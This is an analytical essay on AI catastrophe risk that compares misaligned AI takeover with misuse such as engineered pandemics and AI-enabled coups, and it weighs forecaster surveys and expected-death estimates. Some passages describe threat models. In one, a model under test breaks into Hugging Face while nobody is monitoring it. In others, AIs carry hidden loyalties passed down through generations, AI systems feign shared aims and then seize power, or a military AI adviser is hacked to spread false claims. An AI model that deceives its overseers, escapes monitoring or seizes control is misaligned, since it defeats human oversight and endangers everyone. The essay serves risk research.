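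Failed attempts can also make later ones less likely. Nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors, and Carlsmith expects frightening AI failures to bring recalls, laws and perhaps international bans. This has already happened on a small scale at OpenAI. During testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then paused about two weeks of training and made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required roughly 20% extra computing.

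The choice of endpoint therefore changes how one should see a contained disaster. Someone who counts mass deaths sees it as the harm to be measured, while someone who counts only permanent loss might see it as a warning that improved humanity's chances, provided that people acted on it. The same is true of misuse, since an epidemic that killed 200,000 people would probably lead to much stricter screening of DNA orders.

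### Counting expected deaths instead

Under a threshold, an epidemic that kills 100,001 people counts the same as one that kills four billion. Expected deaths avoid this by multiplying the probability of each outcome by its death toll and adding up the results. The two chains can then end at different outcomes, because the total already accounts for severity, but they must still cover the same period.

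For misuse, Righetti estimates that lone attackers account for 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI help and 14,000 with it, a difference of 12,000. That difference is an average over many years. Most years would have no epidemic caused by a lone attacker, but roughly one year in a hundred would have one, and it might kill a few million people.

The figure of 14,000 applies to a future AI that passes two tests, with no new safeguards in place. First, a controlled trial shows that access to the AI enables an additional 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to make a virus as complex as influenza. Second, a panel of experts rates the attack plans made with its help as satisfactory. An AI that could also help discover new viruses would raise the total to 50,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimate was an increase of about 6,000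 deaths, from 2,000 to 8,000.

For takeover, suppose that Carlsmith's full chain is right at 5.14%, that the risk covers 45 years, and that half of humanity would die in a takeover. The last figure is a mere assumption here. Expected deaths per year are then

0.0514 × 4,000,000,000 ÷ 45 ≈ 4.6 million.

That is about 380 times the 12,000 from AI-assisted lone attackers. To find the takeover risk at which the two are equal, multiply 12,000 by 45 years and divide by the four billion deaths:

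12,000 × 45 ÷ 4,000,000,000 ≈ 0.014%, or about one in 7,400.

Failed takeover attempts, which made up more than half of the shortened chain, hardly matter in this calculation. They occur in 8% of futures, and even a million deaths in each of those futures would add only about 1,800 deaths a year.

The misuse figure is based on Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000, which are medians from a simulation, with 90% ranges of 146 to 35,000 and 1,200 to 305,000. An expected value should be an average, and the high end of a range this lopsided pulls the average well above the median. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the averages are about 8,000 and 58,000, and AI assistance would add around 50,000 deaths a year. Takeover would still be about 90 times worse, and the two would be equal at a takeover risk of 0.056%.

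A much larger gap in the comparison is that Righetti covers only one kind of misuse, and calls it "just one narrow" pathway. The estimate leaves out anthrax and other agents that don't spread from person to person, states' biological weapons programmes, and all misuse of AI that doesn't involve biology. All misuse together would match 4.6 million deaths a year if there were a 0.57% annual chance of an attack that killed 800 million people. A lone attacker's epidemic would be very unlikely to kill that many. States and large organised groups might, and a fair comparison of expected deaths would depend mostly on them.

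### Letting a small probability decide

Critics of ranking risks by expected deaths object that a tiny, poorly grounded probability can decide the result. Nobody has evidence precise enough to tell a takeover risk of 0.014% from one of 0.14% or 0.0014%, yet the ranking of takeover against lone attackers depends on which is correct. Anyone can win the argument by describing an outcome so terrible that even a very small probability is enough. Philosophers call the extreme form of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of honesty seems to justify handing it over.

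The objection has some force here, because modest doubts can multiply into a very small number. A sceptic who gave each of Carlsmith's six premises about 23% would arrive at 0.014%, as would one who granted the first two and gave each of the other four about 11%. Neither 23% nor 11% looks extreme by itself. But this is also where the bias against long chains would distort the estimate most, since a sceptic may be doubting each premise for the same reason and so counting one doubt several times.

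Defenders of expected deaths can reply that their method limits the effect of tiny probabilities when it counts only living people. No disaster can kill more than eight billion of them, so a sufficiently unlikely takeover always has fewer expected deaths than lone attackers. If the loss were the 500 trillion future people in Carl Sagan's estimate, the takeover risk needed to match lone attackers would fall from one in 7,400 to about one in 900 million. The worry about tiny probabilities is therefore much more serious for people who extend both chains to permanent loss than for people who stop at deaths.

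They can also reply that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the problem, because someone who spends everything on biosecurity and nothing on preventing takeover is still making a bet about the odds, or about how much good the money can do. Carlsmith makes a similar point about long-range forecasts. The evidence is poor on both sides, since the top of Righetti's range for expected deaths with AI help is about 250 times the bottom.

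The second reply seems right, but it doesn't tell people how to act on a probability they don't trust. A sensible compromise is to ask only whether the risk of takeover is above or below the break-even point. If lone attackers are the only misuse, that point is one in 7,400, and most people who have thought about Carlsmith's argument will have a view on whether takeover is more likely than that. If other kinds of misuse added two million expected deaths a year, the break-even point would rise to about 2.3%. That is well within the range over which Carlsmith's own estimate drifts, so the ranking would then depend on an unstable judgement.

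## The view that misuse can itself end in permanent disempowerment

A terrorist who releases a virus wants people to die, but the survivors still govern themselves unless the epidemic is bad enough to bring down civilisation. A president, general or company boss who uses AI to seize power is also misusing it, but wants lasting control over everyone else. If the seizure succeeds worldwide, nearly all of humanity has no say in its future, which is also the outcome in Carlsmith's fifth premise. On this view, the two chains end differently because the wrong misuse chain was chosen. Comparing takeover with a seizure of power removes the mismatch without extending the epidemic chain to extinction or cutting the takeover chain short.

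### How a few people could take power and keep it

Rulers have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak a plan or drag their feet, and workers can strike. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They have in mind systems that beat the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Laid out as a chain, their account has five links:

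1. AI systems replace so many soldiers and officials that a ruler no longer needs people to cooperate.
2. One person or a small group controls those systems.
3. They take over a state, and resistance inside it fails.
4. That state comes to dominate the rest of the world.
5. Their control never ends.

The replacement need not be complete. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from stepping in. As for officials, Davidson and colleagues work out how large an AI workforce might be. They cite an estimate that the largest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ calculations a second, and they put the human brain at the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain, the number of copies the company could run at once would lie between

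10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion.

The range is enormous, but even the low end is comparable to a national civil service that works day and night. Replacing soldiers would also take a great many drones and robots, as well as chips.

A small group could get control of such systems openly or in secret. A head of state could insist that military AI obey them personally, which would be easier during a war. A company's chief executive could tell its AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, and each generation would pass it on until the army bought the result. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves. Davidson and colleagues imagine a coup in which a handful of officers have sole access to the best hacking tools. They break into the AI adviser that the rest of the military relies on and make it tell everyone that the coup has broad support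 and has already succeeded.

Resistance would be harder than it is now, because strikes lose their force once AI can do the strikers' work. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would also have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, which is often already a problem in countries rich in natural resources.

Capturing one country, even the United States, would not disempower humanity. Davidson and colleagues think very fast AI progress could let the leading country dominate the others by stopping them from developing powerful AI, inventing weapons that shift the military balance as much as nuclear weapons did, or growing its economy much faster than theirs. The leading country's rulers could then build AI systems to preserve and pursue their aims indefinitely. If they controlled only one country, other countries could prevent this, unless those countries had signed lasting treaties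 not to interfere.

Most of the detail in their account concerns the capture of a single state, so the endpoint error can easily creep back in. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance by 2070 that a small group uses AI to take over a leading country, a 30% chance that it then dominates the world, and a 50% chance that its control is permanent. Then

0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.015, or 1.5%.

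At Carlsmith's original 5% estimate for AI takeover, human takeover is less than a third as likely as AI takeover when both are compared at the same outcome. It would seem twice as likely if the comparison counted every successful coup, whatever happened afterward.

Davidson and colleagues don't estimate the probability of the chain or say how many people would try to seize power. They think countermeasures could make the risk very low. Armies could buy AI from several independent suppliers, auditors could search systems for hidden loyalties, and large operations could require approval from several officers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, so people willing to seize a state are not rare. But we can't use those coups to estimate the chance that someone will rule the whole world, or rule it forever, because nobody has done either.

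### Killing people or ruling them

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries more about seizures of power than about mass killing. His January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* covers them in separate chapters. In the chapter on destruction, he observes that people with the skill to release a plague rarely want to, but AI could give that skill to disturbed loners who do. He sees a serious risk of a major attack over a few years, with casualties possibly in the millions or more. He grants that most such people may lack the patience for a project lasting months, but he calls this flimsy protection, partly because ideological terrorists can be very patient.

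The chapter on power concerns larger and more established actors, and Amodei writes that we should worry about them too, "likely substantially more so". He lists the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether he thinks a seizure of power is more likely than a major attack or only worse. His greater worry could rest entirely on severity, since one chapter's worst case is a global dictatorship and the other mostly discusses attacks that kill millions.

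Amodei's remedy also carries a risk. He wants democracies to lead in powerful AI so that they can contain autocracies, with firm limits on how they use it at home. Davidson and colleagues warn that a large lead for any single AI project makes a coup more likely, even in a democracy. The two positions are compatible if several competing projects share the democratic lead, but not if a government merges those projects into one.

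Martin (2024), in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, comes close to the opposite ranking. Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, Martin uses "misuse" broadly, for catastrophes that come mainly from human decisions about AI and not from AI acting against its operators. The categories draw on a 2019 survey that spread existential catastrophe over several scenarios. Martin rates each category for likelihood and, separately, for the chance that it becomes an existential catastrophe if it happens:

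| Category | Likelihood | Chance of existential catastrophe | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High | Wars have clear routes to massive destruction, and AI could make them more likely |
| Totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high | Totalitarian states are rare, but a stable global one would be terrible |
| Decay | High | Moderate to low | AI could easily weaken societies, but mostly without an obvious route to permanent loss |

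Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat overall. Martin also scores individual scenarios out of 10 for likelihood and for the chance of existential catastrophe, and these scores rank destruction above tyranny. A scenario in which AI-designed weapons spread among terrorists and a pandemic kills more than half of humanity scores 5 and 8. World conquest by China scores 2 and 6, and a totalitarian ideology that spreads through propaganda and economic pressure scores 3 and 5. The terrorism scenario scores higher than both routes to tyranny on both measures, which counts against the view that terrorism is the wrong misuse chain to look at.

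The scores are weak evidence, though. Martin says they come from initial intuition and judgement, not from rigorous evidence or analysis. They are also not probabilities. A scenario in which companies rush unreliable AI into everyday life scores 7 out of 10 for likelihood, yet Martin warns readers not to infer that it is more than 50% likely. Multiplying a scenario's two scores would give a number with no clear meaning. Keeping them separate still shows that Martin and Amodei agree that a permanent global tyranny would be terrible but disagree about whether anybody could establish one.

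Much of that disagreement concerns how far ahead the leader in AI could get. Martin thinks a would-be conqueror would need a military advantage equal to more than 100 years of progress, and that this is unlikely because technology spreads too easily. Amodei expects each generation of AI to help build the next, which could turn a small lead into a runaway one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that one project's AI could do more of the thinking behind new weapons in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If "months" means six, a one-year lead would be worth about 20 years of ordinary research. That is a large advantage, but reaching Martin's threshold at that pace would take a lead of about five years. It could take less time if the pace keeps rising, or more if factories and field tests slow progress.

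Martin and Amodei also disagree about nuclear deterrence. Martin argues that a conqueror would need to be confident of winning a nuclear war. Amodei replies that AI might locate nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He adds that in a takeover by surveillance and propaganda, there might never be a clear moment to threaten a nuclear response. Neither argument settles the matter. Amodei's second reply doesn't depend on a technical breakthrough against submarines, but it does require persuasion far more powerful than anything yet seen, which Martin also considers speculative.

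Terrorism can also lead to tyranny. In another of Martin's scenarios, democracies face repeated attacks with biological weapons, drones and hacking tools, and adopt mass surveillance as a temporary measure. The attacks continue, the surveillance becomes permanent, and the democracies turn into something close to the dictatorships they feared. An epidemic that killed a tiny share of humanity could then contribute to permanent disempowerment because of how governments responded to it.

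### The 2026 summit survey

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed the leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk who were due to attend. Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, 43, or 73%, wanted their field to put more resources into AI-enabled human takeover. On a scale from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more", the average was +0.78. The average for misaligned takeover was −0.14, mainly because people who expected advanced AI to arrive later wanted less work on that risk.

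These answers don't show that the group thought human takeover was more likely. The question was about where extra resources should go, and someone could think that misaligned takeover is the larger danger but that enough people already work on it. Respondents may also have interpreted the question differently, since some probably assumed a fixed budget and others a growing one.

A critic also objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, and had put memos urging more work on human takeover on the reading list. One organiser replied that attendees themselves had voted those memos up, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. This makes it less likely that the memos produced the result, but it doesn't show that the group was representative of people who study AI risk.

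The survey's median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. The question combines two outcomes, and one respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The question also covers every cause, so extinction from a nuclear war unrelated to AI would count. It is also unclear whether a human dictatorship counts as "human disempowerment", since a few humans would still be in charge. Nobody can therefore divide the 25% between misuse and misaligned takeover, or tell how much of it is human takeover.

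### Whether rule by a few people would last

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, supporters deserted, the people revolted or a foreign power intervened. AI could make all of these less of a threat to a regime. An AI workforce would not desert, and it could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death. Martin adds that medicine might extend rulers' lives. A human regime could thus have some of the features that might make AI rule permanent, such as systems that don't age.

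Martin still doubts that such a regime would be total. Some dissent would survive, and countries would probably still differ from one another, especially if the ideology had spread by persuasion. But a regime could tolerate private dissent for centuries if nobody could act on it, so these points are a better argument against total control than against permanent control.

Foreign powers are the more serious obstacle to permanent disempowerment, but Amodei describes a future in which they would not help the people being repressed. Several autocracies might each have powerful AI and be too evenly matched for any of them to conquer the rest. Each could still repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI to resist with. This outcome would not require a global conqueror or a century-long lead. It would also be less likely to be permanent, because one rival might eventually overtake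 the others, or a single free country might survive and help their subjects.

A human ruler might also lose power to the AI. Davidson and colleagues note that people could stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims, and hold power until those systems seized it for themselves. A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust AI with the seizure of power and could hardly use other people to keep it in check. If the AI did take over, humanity would be permanently disempowered even though the human regime was brief.

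If an AI hijacks a coup it was helping people carry out, the outcome counts as both misuse and AI takeover, so a combined estimate should include it only once. Better alignment would reduce these hijackings but could make the remaining coups more likely to succeed, since a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys.

### Whether it would be as bad

*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a human ruler could be worse than an AI with aims of its own, though many people assume the opposite. Forethought argues that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most of us. It expects future systems to meet human standards better than a randomly chosen person would, although more training for economically useful work could make them less kind.

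However, a randomly chosen person is unlikely to seize the world, and so is an AI with excellent values. The version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong points out that a takeover selects for bad values in both cases, and that we know much less about the values of future AI. This uncertainty can make AI rulers worse on average than human ones, even if AI systems have better values on average. In an invented example, people's values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where higher scores are better. AI values follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, because we are less sure about them. If only those scoring below −2 ever seize power, the average human ruler scores about −2.4 and the average AI ruler about −3.6. If the standard deviation for AI were also 1, the average AI ruler would score about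 −2.3, slightly better than the average human ruler.

Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disagreed about whether a human takeover could lead to extinction. One argued that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, whereas an AI that had seized power would have unpredictable goals, many of which could lead to extinction. Another replied that we can't infer from history what a person with absolute power would do, because even Hitler needed other people's cooperation, while a ruler served by AI might replace nearly everyone. The first reader answered that most of what people want, beyond food and shelter, involves other people, whether it's to be loved or to make everyone cower. The second thought that AI companions could satisfy those wishes too.

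The first reader seems to have the stronger case about extinction. Rulers who want admirers, or victims, have a reason to keep people alive, and a misaligned AI may have none. But Martin notes that the worst totalitarian futures could involve so much suffering that they would be worse than extinction. A cruel person also seems more likely than an indifferent AI to want suffering for its own sake.

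The same reader offered another argument for preferring human rule: things may improve as long as people survive, but not after extinction. That is a good reason to prefer a dictatorship to extinction when nobody knows how long the dictatorship will last. It isn't a reason to prefer permanent human rule to permanent AI rule, because a regime that eventually ends was never permanent. The chance of change should lower the estimated probability that human control persists. It shouldn't also make permanent human rule count as less bad, because that would discount human takeover twice.

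## What forecasters say when asked about both endpoints

People who worry about AI often express their worry as one number, nicknamed "p(doom)". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some mean human extinction, while others include outcomes such as the collapse of civilisation. Two people who say 5% and 20% may therefore agree about AI and differ only in which endpoint they mean. Measuring how much the endpoint matters requires asking the same people about the same dangers at more than one endpoint, which few researchers have done.

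### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams, wrote down their arguments and tried to change one another's minds. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 until then, so on long-run questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives forecasters a reason to take the question seriously, but it doesn't reward them for being right about the future.

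A catastrophe again means that at least 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people survive. Hadshar and the institute give the median forecasts for AI and nuclear weapons, and Williams gives those for pathogens in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The last column below is the extinction figure divided by the catastrophe figure.

| Cause, by 2100 | Who answered | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
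|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |

Superforecasters thought AI was about 2.7 times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but 38 times as likely to cause extinction, meaning the death of nearly everyone. They thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They considered natural pathogens slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe, but far less likely to cause extinction.

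The experts' figures hardly move. AI leads engineered pathogens by 4 to 1 at catastrophe and by 3 to 1 at extinction.

The difference comes from the chance that a global catastrophe goes on to end humanity, which is e in the formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues. The last column gives rough values for it. The two groups' values are close for AI, at 18% and 25%, but differ by a factor of more than 25 for engineered pathogens. Superforecasters presumably doubted that a virus could reach the most isolated people, and the biorisk experts seem to have doubted it much less.

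The biorisk experts' answers look odd beside their estimates for lower death tolls. Participants also estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within five years. The median was 4% for superforecasters and 10.25% for biorisk experts. Taken together, the experts' medians imply that an epidemic that had killed 80 million people would have about a 30% chance of killing 800 million, and that one that had killed 800 million would have a 33% chance of killing nearly everyone. That could be right if the experts were imagining attackers who wanted to kill everyone, but it could also be because different experts answered different questions.

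Participants also forecast how many biological attacks would kill at least 100,000 people by 2050, the death toll at which the 2025 survey's misuse chain ends. The superforecasters' medians were 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by anyone else. The biorisk experts' median was zero for both, although their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers, or may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. They may also have expected most of the danger after 2050. If they were thinking of an AI attacker, part of their pathogen estimate belongs to the takeover chain.

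The period affects the order as well. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for AI and nuclear weapons at three dates:

| By | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.50% | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 1.83% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.38% | 0.074% |

Forecasters consider nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but AI three times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2050. Comparing a 2030 forecast for one risk with a 2100 forecast for the other could therefore put them in the wrong order, even if both forecasts are about the same outcome.

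### How much weight the ratios can bear

The 38-to-1 ratio does not compare takeover with misuse, because neither question was limited to one of them. The organisers asked for the probability that "artificial intelligence will cause" extinction, without limiting the question to misaligned AI. Some teams wrote about armed forces adopting AI they didn't understand and ending up in a nuclear war, or about the use of AI in work on pathogens. The pathogen question also covered attacks in which AI played no role. A forecaster could reasonably have counted a terrorist's AI-designed virus under both questions.

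AI's lead would shrink if misuse were removed from the AI figure and widen if attacks made without AI were removed from the pathogen figure, and nobody knows which correction is larger. The organisers also asked about deaths rather than disempowerment, so a takeover that killed less than a tenth of humanity would count as neither a catastrophe nor an extinction.

The pathogen figures are less reliable than the AI figures. The organisers feared that debating how a virus might kill everyone would produce dangerous information, so they asked these questions in a separate survey, without discussion or written reasons. They ran it before the tournament and again afterwards, when 73 superforecasters and only seven biorisk experts answered. Between the two rounds, the superforecasters' median for extinction from engineered pathogens fell roughly tenfold. With the earlier figure and the same AI forecast,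 the AI-to-pathogen ratio for extinction would have been about 4 to 1, not much above the ratio for catastrophe. Most of the difference between the superforecasters' two ratios therefore depends on which survey round one uses.

The experts' ratios have a different defect. They compare about 30 AI experts' views on AI with seven biorisk experts' views on pathogens, and people may rate their own subject as more dangerous. Williams reports that experts from other fields and generalists in existential risk also ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear war, at both endpoints. That supports the order of the risks, though not the size of the gap. The biorisk experts were also an unusual sample, since the original 14 included eight graduate students and the institute had recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk. In a reply to a reader of Williams, the institute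 said it expected these experts to be more worried than, for example, people at a typical global health security conference.

A ratio of two medians can also differ from the median forecaster's ratio. Suppose three people put AI and pathogens at 6% and 1%, at 3% and 3%, and at 1% and 1%. The medians are 3% for AI and 1% for pathogens, a threefold difference, although two of the three people think the risks are equal. Medians for separate risks also may not add up to the median for the total risk. The superforecasters' extinction medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and disasters such as asteroids add up to 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause.

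Forecasts also vary widely around the median. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that at the 5th percentile, excluding people who answered zero, the nuclear extinction forecast is about seven times the AI one, whereas at the median the AI forecast is higher. Very small probabilities are hard to state consistently. When the organisers asked members of the public an extinction question, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing and about 1 in 15 million with another. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities, but the difference between 0.01% and 0.1% may still mean less to them than the difference between 1% and 10%.

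### A survey with three death thresholds

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) helps with the wording problem because its AI question was narrower. It reports the original results from the Oxford conference whose pandemic estimates appeared earlier. Participants gave separate estimates of how many people superintelligent AI would kill before 2100. That wording is closer to misaligned takeover than "caused by AI" is, though it might also cover an obedient AI that killed on somebody's orders.

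| Threshold | Engineered pandemic | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million dead | 30% | 10% |
| At least 1 billion dead | 10% | 5% |
| Human extinction | 2% | 5% |

Forecasters consider an engineered pandemic three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but they consider AI 2.5 times as likely as a pandemic to cause extinction. Their median for AI is the same for a billion deaths as for extinction, as if an AI that had killed a billion people would almost certainly kill everyone else.

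The two columns measure slightly different things. Participants estimated total deaths from AI but only the deaths from the single biggest pandemic. This makes the lower thresholds easier for AI to reach. Pandemics still lead at those thresholds, so correcting the mismatch should make the reversal larger.

Sandberg and Bostrom warn that the results need "a grain of salt" because they left out people who didn't answer, some of whom may have meant zero, and because biases such as the availability heuristic (judging an event likely because examples come easily to mind) probably affected the remaining answers. The survey is also 18 years old. Even so, both its respondents and the superforecasters rated the risk from AI higher relative to the risk from engineered pathogens when the endpoint was closer to extinction. The tournament's experts did not show this pattern, but only seven of them answered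 about pathogens.

### What has happened since 2022

The tournament's forecasts of how fast AI would progress have been poor so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the 38 questions that had an answer by 2025. Four concerned AI benchmarks, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across the four benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

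Faster-than-expected AI progress is a reason to raise the pathogen figures as well as the AI figures, because it could also help somebody make a virus sooner. We can't infer from it which figures should rise more.

It also doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that continued existing trends. Accuracy on these short-run questions was also almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-run risk.

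After the tournament, some participants gave estimates that help adjust for faster progress. They estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour or that transforms the world as much, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, compared with the 0.225% that the same people had given for extinction from AI without that assumption. The experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. The comparison is imperfect because the later question covered extinction from any cause, but it suggests that much of the superforecasters' low estimate came from doubting that such AI would arrive in time. That doubt is much harder to hold now than it was in 2022.

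Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after months of argument, neither group had materially changed the other's views. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Karger and colleagues think this pattern is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of being proved wrong soon.

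The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, chosen because they disagreed. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, a difference of more than 160 times. Moving the endpoint from catastrophe to extinction changes the superforecasters' AI figure by a factor of less than six. So the choice of forecaster can affect the absolute estimate of AI risk far more than the choice of endpoint does.

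### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent forecasts cover a wider range of harms but rarely include extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a median probability of 62% that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%.

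The experts then estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Their answers depended on how quickly AI advances before 2030:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Raising the endpoint from 50 deaths to about 800 million therefore lowers the 2050 figure by a factor of between 12 and 62. For the smaller event, people mostly had in mind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents, so misuse would not clearly be the leading cause at the 50-death threshold unless humans carried out most of the cyberattacks.

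The panel also forecast catastrophes from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk this century to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. Some who gave AI a large share argued that AI is becoming part of every route to catastrophe, which makes a catastrophe without it hard to imagine. If they are right, a question about "AI-related" deaths will become less and less informative about misalignment, because nearly every war or epidemic will count as AI-related.

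*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. The survey combined several kinds of harm in a single threshold. As *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* explains, an outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of such an outcome.

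Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion, would pass this test on cost alone. At Righetti's rate, $100 billion equals about one-eightieth of the million deaths that the same definition requires. This largely explains why one set of experts gives many separate risks a probability of more than 10% over five years, while another gives a catastrophe by 2030 a probability of 1% or less.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that five risks stayed above 10% even if developers and governments took practical precautions: dangerous capabilities in AI systems; weapons and cyberattacks; centralisation of power; environmental harm; and unemployment and inequality. These categories could include an AI takeover, a terrorist attack or a coup, but also a very expensive computer failure.

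Users of Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, have covered both of the more severe endpoints. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* quotes three of their forecasts from May 2023. They gave a 38% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100, a 46% chance that a global catastrophe would be due to an AI failure, and a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying the figures in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives

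0.38 × 0.46 ≈ 17% for an AI catastrophe, and 0.38 × 0.46 × 0.68 ≈ 12% for near-extinction.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports in its updated text that, by March 2026, Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI responsible for about three of the five points. The fall from 12% to 3% isn't good evidence that the danger has shrunk, because the questions differ and different people may have answered them. In 2023, these forecasters put the last link for AI at 68%, compared with the superforecasters' 18%.

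### Separating takeover from other AI disasters

None of these forecasts separates misaligned takeover from misuse. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came closer in 2023 when he published personal guesses for several outcomes. He gave an 11% chance that most humans die because of an AI takeover, and a 9% chance that most die for other reasons connected with AI, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. He put the chance of an AI takeover of any kind at 22%.

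In Christiano's estimates, AI takeover and all other causes are about equally likely to kill most people. If the endpoint is either mass death or AI takeover, takeover accounts for 22% and other causes for 9%. Christiano also gave 15% to other ways of irreversibly spoiling the future, including a permanent dystopia. Including those brings the total to 46%, of which takeover is slightly less than half. Some of the 15% might be AI-enabled takeover by humans, and counting that as misuse would narrow the gap between takeover and misuse.

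The guesses don't all cover the same period. Most cover the ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete, but the 22% includes 7% for a later takeover by AI that other AI has built. Christiano warned readers to treat the figures as having half a significant figure, since an estimate might be 50% one day and 33% another. At that level of precision, the difference between 11% and 9% is meaningless, though the difference between 22% and 9% might be meaningful.

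In a survey published in 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had already led to an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% among possible causes. The endpoint was therefore fixed, and respondents judged only how the world reached it. The options were war, misuse, three forms of AI takeover, and "other scenarios". Seventy-five people answered.

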